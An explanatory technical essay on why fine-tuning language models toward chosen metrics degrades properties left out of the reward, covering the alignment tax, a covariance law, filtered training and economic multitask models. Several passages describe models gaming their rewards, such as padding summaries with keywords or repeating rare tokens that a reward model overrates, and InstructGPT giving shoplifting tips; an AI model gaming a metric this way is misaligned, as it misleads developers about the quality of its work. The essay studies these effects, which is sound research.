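# How fine-tuning a language model on some quality metrics degrades the qualities left out

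## Metrics, properties and what counts as a regression

Fine-tuning takes a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus and trains it further toward the behaviour its developers want. To tell better responses from worse ones, developers choose measures such as whether the answer is correct, whether the code runs, or whether people prefer the response to another. Many other qualities of the responses can get worse while the chosen scores go up.

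Suppose a developer is fine-tuning a model to summarise research reports. Users want summaries that are accurate, complete, brief and clear about uncertainty (a finding reported as tentative should not be presented as settled). The developer has a list of ten main points for each report, and a program counts how many of them a summary covers. The model is trained on that count alone. Its summaries soon cover more points, but they are also twice as long and have lost most phrases like "in a small sample".

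Accuracy, completeness, brevity and frankness are *properties* of the responses, meaning qualities that someone cares about, whether or not anyone measures them. A *metric* is a procedure that scores a property, such as the program that counts main points. The *starting model* is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, and a *regression* is a fall in some property relative to that model. Brevity and frankness have both regressed here. They are also *left-out properties*, because nothing in the training scored them.

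### How developers fine-tune a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling means picking the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same report can yield many summaries that differ in length and in how hedged or blunt they are. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities, which changes the mix of summaries the model produces.

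In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example responses and train the model to make them more likely. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the step that teaches a model the question-and-answer format. The examples can come from people, another model or the model itself. When the model writes its own examples, the developer needs to filter them. *Filtered supervised training* means sampling responses, keeping those that pass chosen criteria, and training the model to imitate them. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, did this in rounds. They had the current model write several responses to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring response to each, then repeated the process with the new model.

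A filter can also be a threshold. If the summariser's developer keeps every summary that covers at least nine of the ten points, and one in five does, the *acceptance rate* is 20%. If the developer also filters for brevity and frankness, the relevant rate is the *joint acceptance rate*, the share of samples that pass all the filters. It cannot exceed the lowest of the separate rates and may be far below it.

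Reinforcement learning uses the bad samples as well as the good ones. The model writes responses, each response receives a single number, the *reward*, and training makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely. Training of this kind is *on-policy* when the responses come from the model in training rather than from some other source. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several responses to one prompt and scores each against the group:

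advantage of response i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the summariser writes four summaries of one report. They cover 8, 8, 4 and 4 main points and are 210, 190, 110 and 90 words long. The mean number of points is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training raises the probability of the first two summaries and lowers that of the others. Length is not part of the calculation, but both favoured summaries are long, and a property that correlates with the reward among the samples tends to change with it.

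The reward can come from an automatic check, such as a matching final answer or a passed test, in which case it is called a *verifiable reward*. It can also come from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which a judge model marks as met or not met. Where no check exists, developers often train a reward model on human choices. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then trained a reward model to predict the rankings. The first response's score minus the second's gives the log odds that a labeller would prefer the first. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turned the language model GPT-3 into OpenAI's InstructGPT.

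A developer who cares about several properties must still combine their rewards into one number, for example by a weighted sum. This step is called *scalarisation*, and it can include a property while hardly protecting it. Suppose the summariser's reward is 0.95 times completeness plus 0.05 times brevity, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering one more main point out of ten adds 0.095 to the reward, while going from perfect brevity to none subtracts only 0.05. Brevity is an *underweighted property* here, because one extra main point can raise the reward even if the summary loses all its brevity.

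Most recipes for human feedback add a restraint. *KL divergence* measures how far the fine-tuned model's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's: sample responses from the fine-tuned model, take the logarithm of how much more probable each one is now than it was at the start, and average. Developers subtract this from the reward, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

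where a larger β holds the model closer to where it began. The penalty falls on welcome and unwelcome changes alike. A summariser with a high β will lose fewer of its hedges and will also gain fewer main points.

### Why developers score only some properties

The developer optimised the summariser for completeness. If the training software also logs the average word count, brevity is measured but not optimised, and the developer can see it regress and stop training. Frankness is unmeasured, so the developer won't know it has regressed until a user notices that a summary states a tentative finding as fact.

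Some qualities are left out of training partly because they are expensive to measure. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every sampled response, so a metric that takes an expert half an hour is practical for an occasional evaluation but not as a reward. Even for training their reward model, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money. They also stopped asking labellers to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", because this required too much guessing about how somebody would eventually use the text.

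Judgments of quality are also noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models usually reach at most 60 to 75% accuracy in predicting held-out human choices. A developer whose judge of frankness errs this often has a reason to keep it out of the reward, since training would also reinforce the judge's mistakes.

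Some properties matter only on rare prompts. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to record about a dozen facts about each response, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected class, and several of these were too rare to show a statistically significant difference between models. They also suspect that InstructGPT tended to go along with false premises because prompts containing them were scarce in the training data. For example, it offered theories about why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

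A property can also be left out of the metrics because nobody thought of it. The InstructGPT labellers were instructed to reward humility about what one knows. When the resulting model was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately, followed by a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned the labellers' preference for hedging. The team had asked for humility but seems to have done nothing comparable to protect direct answers to simple questions.

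A property can also improve without its own score in the reward. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The reward had no separate score for fabrication, but the labellers were instructed to take truthfulness into account when they ranked responses, so fabrication was not entirely outside the reward.

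### The "alignment tax"

The term *alignment tax*, the first name for losses of this kind, came from a broader debate about whether safe AI systems would be less capable. In *Current work in AI alignment*, a talk first given in August 2019, Christiano (2020) spoke of the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the notion to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Wiktionary's entry on the term. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry lists a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky on the extra development time that alignment would take. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the tax by comparing the benchmark scores of language models of different sizes with and without a long prompt of example conversations. The prompt lowered the small models' scores on Python problems and raised those of the two largest.

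The figures that made the term common come from the 2022 InstructGPT paper. The model is long out of date, so they don't show how large the effect is today. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but reinforcement learning on its own lowered scores on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues reported the scores below for the largest model, without worked examples in the prompt.

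| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, reading comprehension with arithmetic (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a likely continuation (accuracy) | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.807 |

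The last column shows the released version, which includes a remedy that recovered much of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation but very little on DROP.

The measured size of a regression depends on which model is used as the baseline. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 14 points below GPT-3 on DROP, but fewer than 3 points below the model with supervised fine-tuning only. Reinforcement learning began from a slightly different supervised model, so this division of the loss between the two training stages is approximate. The test format also matters. When the prompt included worked examples, the supervised model scored 35.85 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.27, so supervised fine-tuning had apparently changed how the model answered questions without examples more than its ability to read a passage. The model after plain reinforcement learning still scored lower, at 27.78.

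In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the leads of the InstructGPT team, later separated this "performance tax" from the money and time that alignment takes. He also proposed measuring it by the extra computation a model needs, when it is used, to get back to its old score. If the model must always write two responses and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The tax can be negative, because fine-tuning sometimes raises benchmark scores that it did not target.

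### Gaming, forgetting and deliberate trade-offs

Besides leaving a property out, a common cause of lower quality after fine-tuning is an error in the metric for a property that developers did choose. If the summariser's program counts a point as covered whenever the right keywords appear, the model can learn to end each summary with a string of keywords, which raises the score without making the summary more complete. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives real cases, including models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives those tokens high scores. It connects these cases to Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

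A property left out of the metrics can degrade even when the metric in use is flawless. Suppose a program scores summaries for completeness by looking for keywords, and the model learns to write strings of keywords. Replacing the program with careful readers who recognise every main point would stop this, but the summaries may still be twice as long as anyone wanted. Lambert and Calandra call both problems "objective mismatch", which makes sense for a developer who wants to know why a rising reward has not produced a better model. But the two problems need different repairs, since a better completeness metric prevents the gaming without making the summaries briefer.

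Forgetting is harder to separate from the effects of the chosen metric. A model that trains for long enough on one kind of task may lose skill at others, whatever the reward. Lin and colleagues regard the alignment tax as this kind of forgetting. As they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, the reward rose while translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then fell as well. The reward also left out translation, so its decline fits both descriptions. Telling them apart would take more than a single run. It would need a control run of the same length, on the same prompts, with a different reward. If translation fell just as far in the control run, the choice of metric did not cause the decline. Narrow training does not always cause forgetting, either. Lambert points to Tülu 3,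 an open model that kept its abilities across a broad set of tasks through a reinforcement-learning stage on mathematics prompts alone.

Finally, a developer may accept a loss on purpose. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. One result was a model that answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with practical tips, which the team attributed to its priorities in training. A law firm might likewise want every main point in its summaries and not care about length. Brevity still regresses in such a case, because it falls relative to the starting model, but nobody needs to repair it. Underweighted properties are harder to classify. The developer who gave brevity a weight of 0.05 chose the number, but perhaps without working out that one extra main point would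 outweigh a total loss of brevity.

A single regression can have several of these causes. Suppose the summaries grow from 100 words to 200. The developer had agreed in advance to 30 of the extra words for better coverage. Another 50 carry main points that the old summaries missed, but at a length no user would have agreed to. The last 20 are keywords that inflate the counting program's score. If the same model has also become worse at translating French, that may be forgetting. A log of average word counts would show only that length had doubled.

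## Why a property left out of the objective moves during training

If a model's summaries that cover more main points already tend to be longer, training it to cover more points will also make its summaries longer. The same reasoning applies to any reward and any property, and a short calculation gives a formula for how far the property moves. The formula depends only on the mix of responses the model already writes, the reward for each, and the strength of the training.

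### The covariance law

The calculation starts from the objective in the previous section, average reward − β × KL divergence. Write η for 1/β, so that a larger η means a weaker restraint and stronger optimisation. Let p(y) be the starting model's probability of writing response y to a prompt, and r(y) the reward for that response. Suppose, unrealistically, that training can set the probability of every response separately, as long as they add up to one. The best distribution is then

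q(y) = p(y) × exp(η × r(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(η × r(y)) over the starting model's responses, and makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives, for any candidate distribution, log Z minus the KL divergence of the candidate from q, all divided by η. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so q is the only distribution that maximizes the objective.

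Now take any property and let g(y) be its score for response y, for example 1 if a summary is brief and 0 if it isn't. After training, the average of g is

(average of g × exp(η × r)) / (average of exp(η × r))

with both averages taken over the starting model's responses. If η is small, exp(η × r) is close to 1 + η × r. Substituting that and dropping the terms in η² leaves

change in the average of g ≈ η × (average of g × r − average of g × average of r)

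The expression in brackets is the covariance of g and r. It is positive if responses with higher rewards tend to have more of the property, negative if they tend to have less, and zero if the two are uncorrelated.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) proves this as Theorem 4.1, with the covariance averaged over the training prompts. The paper states the theorem for objectives that developers combine into one score, but the proof doesn't use a property's weight in that score, so it also holds for a property whose weight is zero. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves an exact version for any strength of optimisation, in which the change in g equals the covariance of g with exp(η × r), divided by Z. That paper studies models' tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the result covers any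 bounded score.

Suppose the summariser, given one report, writes four kinds of summary in the proportions below. The reward is 1 for a complete summary and 0 for an incomplete one, and η is 1. Training multiplies the probability of each complete summary by e, about 2.72, leaves the others unchanged, and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Kind of summary | Before training | Before rescaling | After training |
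|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and brief | 10% | 27.2 | 16.1% |
| Complete only | 30% | 81.5 | 48.3% |
| Brief only | 40% | 40.0 | 23.7% |
| Neither | 20% | 20.0 | 11.9% |

At the start, 50% of the summaries are brief, 40% are complete and 10% are both, so the covariance is 0.10 − 0.50 × 0.40 = −0.10. The first-order formula therefore gives 40% brief summaries after training. The exact figure is 39.8%, and the share of complete summaries rises from 40% to 64.4%. Brevity falls because three-quarters of the complete summaries were long at the start, even though the reward does not penalize brevity. Summaries that are both complete and brief become more common.

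Stronger optimisation pushes brevity down further, though by less than the first-order formula implies.

| η | Complete | Brief | Brief, by the first-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 39.8% | 40% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 32.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 27.9% | 20% |

The share of summaries that are brief never falls below 25%, however large η becomes. Among complete summaries, 25% are brief, so a filter that kept only those would give the same result.

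A developer can end up with a high effective η without choosing one. If training proceeds in rounds, and the KL penalty in each round is measured against the previous round's model, the multiplications accumulate. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) works this out for diffusion models, which mostly generate images, but the algebra is the same for text. If the reward is fixed and each round runs to its optimum, the effective η grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Three rounds at η = 1 would bring the summariser's brevity down to 27.9%, compared with 39.8% if the penalty stayed tied to the starting model throughout.

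### Which properties move, and in which direction

A left-out property can also improve. Suppose that 60% of the complete summaries mention the study's sample size, compared with 20% of the incomplete ones. The same training step raises the overall share that mention it from 36% to 45.8%, even though mentioning it isn't rewarded. Lu and Jiang saw a similar effect when they trained a small model only for correct answers to mathematics problems. Its clarity score, which wasn't part of the reward, rose from 0.03 to 0.89. Part of the link between clarity and correctness was built into the metrics, since the clarity check required an answer in a marked box and the correctness check looked for the answer there.

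If the property and the reward are uncorrelated, the calculation predicts no change. Suppose 30% of complete summaries and 30% of incomplete ones are frank about uncertainty. Shifting probability from one group to the other leaves the frank share at 30%, however hard the developer optimises.

How much a property changes also depends on how much the starting model's responses vary in that property. For a yes-or-no property, Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to the share of responses that have the property times the share that don't. That product is 0.25 for a model whose summaries are brief half the time, but about 0.01 for one whose summaries are brief 99% of the time. Modest optimisation will hardly change how often the second model is brief, but strong optimisation can still make it brief less often if the rare long summaries have very high rewards.

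The formula also shows how a weight in the reward helps a property. When the reward is a weighted sum, a property's covariance with it is the property's weight times its own variance, plus terms from the other properties in the sum. Variance is never negative, so with a positive weight the first term never lowers the covariance. In the example, brevity has a variance of 0.25. If brevity gets weight w and completeness gets 1 − w, the covariance is 0.25w − 0.10(1 − w), which stays negative until w reaches about 0.29. With the weight of 0.05 from the previous section, the covariance is about −0.083 instead of −0.10, so brevity falls nearly as fast as it would with no weight.

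As Lu and Jiang point out, the covariance depends on the current model's responses, so its sign can change during training. Suppose half of the starting model's summaries are rambling and miss most of the main points. These earn a reward of 0, and 20% of them are brief. Another 45% are tidy summaries that cover most of the points. These earn a reward of 1, and 80% are brief. The last 5% are exhaustive and earn a reward of 2, but only 10% of them are brief. Over three rounds at η = 1, the share of brief summaries goes from 46.5% to 53.3%, then to 46.3% and 31.5%. It rises at first because tidy summaries replace rambling ones, then falls as exhaustive summaries replace tidy ones. A developer who checked brevity only after the first round would conclude that training increases it.

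### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation assumed that training could set each response's probability separately. A real model computes all of its probabilities from one set of weights, so an update that favours one response also changes the probabilities of others. For example, an update may make complete summaries more likely by making long sentences more likely, including in responses that earn no reward. A property uncorrelated with the reward can therefore change too. Lu and Jiang recover the covariance formula for a particular kind of gradient update, but only for a model with a separate parameter for each possible response, which is far more parameters than any language model has.

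The covariances don't predict every decline. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to write summaries, its coverage score collapsed. Coverage measures how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the model's summary. Yet its covariance with the reward was positive on average and negative on only 2% of the training prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the formula being local, since it describes one update rather than a whole run. That can't be the full explanation, because a run is a series of updates. Either the covariance turned negative during the few updates in which most of the fall happened, or the fall came from something the derivation ignores, such as shared weights or updates too large for a first-order approximation.

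Algorithms such as GRPO also *clip* their updates. They track the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the response. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the favoured direction, the token stops contributing to the update. Lu and Jiang prove that clipping doesn't reverse a predicted improvement in a property if the part of the update it removes is small enough relative to that improvement. The same argument applies to a predicted decline. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This never changes the sign of the covariance on a single prompt, but it gives more weight to prompts whose rewards vary little, which can change the sign of the average over all prompts.

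Finally, the formula applies only to the prompts used in training. If the summariser learns from research reports, the covariance between completeness and brevity on those reports doesn't determine how long its emails will be. That depends on how the change in the weights generalises, which a developer has to find out by testing.

### Effort and incomplete objectives

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a similar problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) for several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and written and spoken communication.

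Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, gives a compact statement of the model: the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task so as to maximise expected pay minus the private cost of the effort. The total amount of effort isn't fixed, but each further unit costs more than the last. What happens to an unpaid task depends on how the tasks interact in the cost. Suppose a teacher puts b units of effort into basic skills and c units into curiosity, at a cost of

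½b² + ½c² + k × b × c − m × (b + c)

where m stands for the teacher's enjoyment of the work. Set m so that, without any bonus, the teacher puts 10 units into each task. Then introduce a bonus of 3 per unit of effort on basic skills.

| Interaction between the tasks | Basic skills | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other more tiring (k = 0.5) | 10 → 14 | 10 → 8 |
| None (k = 0) | 10 → 13 | 10 → 10 |
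| Each makes the other easier (k = −0.5) | 10 → 14 | 10 → 12 |

The unmeasured task suffers only in the first row, where the tasks are what economists call substitutes, and benefits in the last row, where they are complements. The example also assumes, as Holmstrom and Milgrom do explicitly, that teachers do some of the unmeasured work without being paid for it, because otherwise there would be no unmeasured work to lose. Similarly, a language model is somewhat brief and frank before anyone rewards those qualities.

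Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same mathematical form as the multitask model. Average completeness and average brevity replace the two efforts, and the reward replaces pay. The disutility of effort becomes the smallest KL divergence that achieves a given pair of averages, which is zero at the starting model. Completeness and brevity behave as substitutes if their covariance is negative and as complements if it is positive. The covariance law is thus a version of the multitask model in which the developer can estimate the interaction by sampling responses and scoring them.

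Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that the best contract may have no bonus. In their example, a homeowner hires a building contractor whose timely completion can be measured but whose courtesy and attention to detail can't. Under their assumptions, a fixed wage is better than any bonus for finishing on time. They make the strong assumptions that effort moves freely between the tasks and that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor puts no effort into the unmeasured part. When work on one task makes the other easier, the best bonus is larger under the same theory.

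*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts that leave things out. Nearly all contracts between people are incomplete, but law and custom fill many of the gaps. Someone who agrees to buy 100 pounds of peas doesn't expect to pay for rotten ones, even if the contract never mentions rot. A reward for completeness has no such implied term about length. The paper also notes a difference from employment. A worker has their own interests, whereas the developer sets the AI's goal, so any conflict comes from the gap between the stated reward and what the developer wanted.

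In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled what happens when an incomplete objective is optimised without limit. In their model, the world has several attributes that people value, but the optimiser's objective includes only some of them. Raising any attribute uses up a limited resource. Their first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute further, use the freed resource to raise an included one, and score higher.

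They illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and quality start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, which uses up the whole resource. The total is 18.8. As the optimiser shifts resources toward revenue and quality, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

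A second theorem gives conditions under which the total ends below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes. One condition is that every sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad. Another is that some attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere. The example doesn't meet the second condition, because its attributes can't fall below zero. If all four attributes had started at 3, the total would have risen from 12 to 14.1 even if diversity and well-being fell to zero. Revenue and quality could also each have reached 6.4 before diversity or well-being had to fall.

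Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that small improvements in the objective do raise total value if the objective consists of the attributes that matter most at the margin and the optimiser wastes nothing. They advise optimising for a while, reassessing which attributes matter most, and revising the objective. Fine-tuning runs are finite and usually include a restraint, so this result may be closer to practice than what happens in the limit.

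### Is the loss inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further. They conclude that neglect of unmeasured properties is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", whatever the training method. In their model an AI system divides a limited budget of effort among several properties, and each property improves with the effort spent on it, at a diminishing rate. The system's behaviour is partly driven by the evaluation and partly by what the developer truly values, in proportions λ and 1 − λ. A measured property therefore has an effective weight of

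λ × its weight in the evaluation + (1 − λ) × its true weight

while an unmeasured property has only the second term. Wang and Huang prove that every unmeasured property then gets no more effort than it would in the ideal allocation, and generally less. The ideal allocation is the one the developer would choose with the same budget.

Suppose the developer values two properties equally, each with a true weight of 1. The evaluation covers only the first, also with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5, so the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. If the quality of each property is the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split for these effective weights is proportional to their squares. From a budget of 100 units, the measured property gets 80 and the unmeasured one gets 20, instead of the ideal 50 each. The unmeasured property therefore reaches a quality of 4.5 instead of 7.1.

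That shortfall isn't necessarily a regression. Suppose the model was so inept before training that its work amounted to only 10 units of effort on each property. Training then raised its quality on the unmeasured property from 3.2 to 4.5. If the model had instead started with the full 100 units, evenly divided, its quality on that property would have fallen from 7.1 to 4.5. The theorem holds in both cases because its assumptions don't include a starting point. Those assumptions imply that the developer could have done better with a complete evaluation, but not that users will find the new model worse than the old one.

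The assumptions are also open to doubt. One is that each property depends only on its own share of the effort, which rules out careful reading improving both accuracy and completeness. Wang and Huang acknowledge that an unmeasured property may "free-ride" on a measured one. They say that some neglect remains as long as the correlation is imperfect, but they don't prove it. A left-out property could instead end up above its ideal level. If showing more steps makes correct answers more likely, a model trained only on correctness may show more steps than readers want.

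Their second main claim concerns AI systems that use tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and each pair can go wrong in its own way, so the number of properties grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Unless developers expand their evaluations just as fast, the share of properties they measure shrinks toward zero. Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion therefore keeps getting worse, but that doesn't follow from their model. Suppose the example above had 100 equally valuable properties instead of two, still with only one measured. The measured property would get 3.9% of the effort instead of an ideal 1%, and each of the others would get 0.97%. Each unmeasured property would then fall 3% short of its ideal share, compared with 60% when there were only two properties. Low coverage still makes failures harder to find, but it doesn't necessarily mean that effort is badly divided.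 Wang and Huang leave experiments on their predictions to future work.

It is also unclear what a language model's "effort budget" would be. The most literal candidate is response length, since hedges and main points compete for words under a strict word limit. Computation is a weaker candidate because a standard language model does roughly the same amount for each token, whether the token belongs to a careful qualification or an empty phrase. A blunt sentence therefore saves computation only if it is shorter. The model's weights are also finite, but the economic argument does not show that politeness and arithmetic compete for them.

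The covariance example needs no such budget. Its only limit is that probabilities add up to 100%, and the model could put all of its probability on summaries that are both complete and brief. Training doesn't move it there because those summaries earn no more reward than long complete ones, which were three times as common at the start. A reward that also counted brevity could push both properties toward 100%, but not if there were a real shortage. For example, ten main points won't fit into 30 words, so a developer who insists on that length will have to give up some of them.

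## How training on filtered samples changes properties the filter ignores

Filtered supervised training is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, because the developer only has to choose which responses to keep and then train the model to imitate them. It still changes properties the filter ignores, because responses that pass a filter usually also differ from those that fail in ways the filter doesn't check.

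Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran the procedure on a small scale with Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model. Each problem applies several filters and transformations to a range of integers and asks for one number, such as the sum of what remains. The model wrote 192 responses to each of 100 problems, and a program compared the final number in each with the correct answer. Chaudhry kept the correct responses and removed exact duplicates, which left 7,961 of 19,200. Chaudhry then trained the model to reproduce these token by token, over several passes through the set. In a three-round variant, each newly trained model wrote the samples for the next round. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a much larger run, in which the developers of a model for physical-world agents sampled four reasoning traces per question, applied three filters and kept about a million examples.

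### The selection identity

A short calculation gives the effect of a filter on any property. Write a(y) for the probability that the filter keeps response y. A fixed rule makes this 0 or 1, while an unreliable judge can put it in between. The average of a(y) over all samples is the acceptance rate. If g(y) is the property's score, as before, its average among the kept samples is

(average of g × a) / (average of a)

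Subtracting the average of g over all samples leaves

change in the average of g = (covariance of g and a) / (acceptance rate)

This formula is exact, unlike the first-order formula for reinforcement learning. For the summariser, keeping only complete summaries changes the share of brief ones by −0.10 / 0.40 = −0.25, from 50% to 25%.

The same identity is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In that equation, reproductive success takes the place of acceptance. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) extends the equation to cultural selection and to learning from consequences.

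Stricter filters tend to cause larger changes in the properties they ignore. The change in a property's average, measured in standard deviations, equals the property's correlation with acceptance times the square root of (1 − acceptance rate) / acceptance rate. Suppose summary length has a standard deviation of 50 words and a correlation of 0.2 with passing the filter. If half the summaries pass, the kept ones average 10 words longer than the full set. If the correlation stays the same, they average 30 words longer when 10% pass and 70 when 2% pass.

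A filter also changes the mix of prompts. Of Chaudhry's 100 problems, 34 were hard for the starting model, and these supplied only 595 (7%) of the kept responses. Suppose half of the summariser's reports are short and half are long. The filter passes 80% of the summaries of short reports and 20% of the summaries of long ones. Of all the summaries sampled, 20% are frank for short reports and 60% for long reports. Even if frankness and acceptance are unrelated within each group, the frank share falls from 40% of all samples to 28% of the kept ones. A model that can tell the two kinds of report apart need not become less frank about either, because it learns to write a summary given a report. But it trains on only a quarter as many summaries of long reports as of short ones, and what it learns from the short ones may affect how it summarises the long ones. Keeping the best response to each prompt,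 as Lin and colleagues did, avoids this imbalance.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) compares training on about 1,000 reasoning traces with training on only the 421 that reached a correct answer. The filter mostly removed long, exploratory attempts at hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. Training on the unfiltered set produced the better model, although that set was also more than twice as large.

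The same filter can favour long answers in one data set and not in another. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, scored the examples in two public collections by how closely the response matches the prompt in meaning. They then looked at the examples whose responses were longest relative to their prompts. A filter that kept the best-matching third of the data (by tokens) would keep 48.7% of these examples in the Natural Instructions collection and 20.0% in the FLAN collection.

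### What imitation adds

The identity describes the kept samples, and a model still has to be trained on them. With unlimited samples, ideal training would produce the starting model restricted to responses that pass the filter. The training objective doesn't include the reason a response was kept, so the model learns a summary's headings, opening phrase and length with the same weight per token as its main points.

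Models pick up incidental features of their training samples. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models that solve synthetic arithmetic problems in steps a program can check. When every training solution contained unnecessary steps, the trained model added an average of 2.5 unneeded quantities per solution, and only 40% of its solutions had none. When the model was trained on the standard solutions, which had no unnecessary steps, 99.9% had none. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep the padded solutions. It would also keep some faulty reasoning, since 31.6% of correct answers to problems with 23 operations came with an invalid derivation.

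Filtered training can also improve a property the filter ignores. Chaudhry's program accepted a correct number wherever it appeared in a response, but training still raised the share of responses with the requested answer line from 77% to between 82% and 85%. When the model always chose its most probable next token, its accuracy hardly changed, from 67.3% before training to between 65.9% and 69.6% after, depending on the set of problems.

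In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), filtering the training explanations made a student model correct itself less often. The student corrected itself 0.83 times per response when trained on unfiltered explanations and 0.15 times when trained on filtered ones. The teacher model's rate was 0.28. The paper attributes the drop to the filter removing explanations that leaked the correct diagnosis, in which the teacher often disputed the answer it had seen. Much of the unfiltered student's self-correction was therefore probably an artefact of these leaks, but the filtered student also corrected itself less often than its teacher.

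Filtered training uses only the accepted samples. If headings are equally common in accepted and rejected responses, GRPO's upward and downward pushes on them roughly cancel, while filtered training only pushes upward. With unlimited fresh samples, this doesn't change how often the model uses headings, because they are no more common in the kept set than in the model's own output. But a model that trains on a small set several times starts to reproduce those samples. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) also points out this risk.

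Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, isolated this effect by training without any filter. In each of five rounds, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its own answers. The acceptance rate was 100%, so the selection identity predicts no change in any property. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test changed little, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but calibration got worse. The researchers had corrected the starting model's confidence to match its accuracy, and after five rounds average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 points. Among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

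Most of the loss of variety in the model's outputs came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from a common sampling setting that excludes unlikely tokens. In a single run without either, the outputs stayed as varied as at the start. Sumit and colleagues also tried a filter that kept the half of the answers the model was most confident about. Overconfidence reached 4.6 points, compared with roughly zero after training on a random half, but they tested the filter in only one run.

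### Repeated rounds

Suppose a fixed rule keeps only complete summaries and the model learns to imitate them perfectly. A second round then changes nothing, because every new summary passes. Actual training usually moves the model only part of the way toward the kept summaries. If 50% of the model's summaries are brief at first, compared with 25% of the kept ones, and each round closes half the remaining gap, the model's share falls to 37.5%, then 31.3%, then 28.1%, and approaches 25%.

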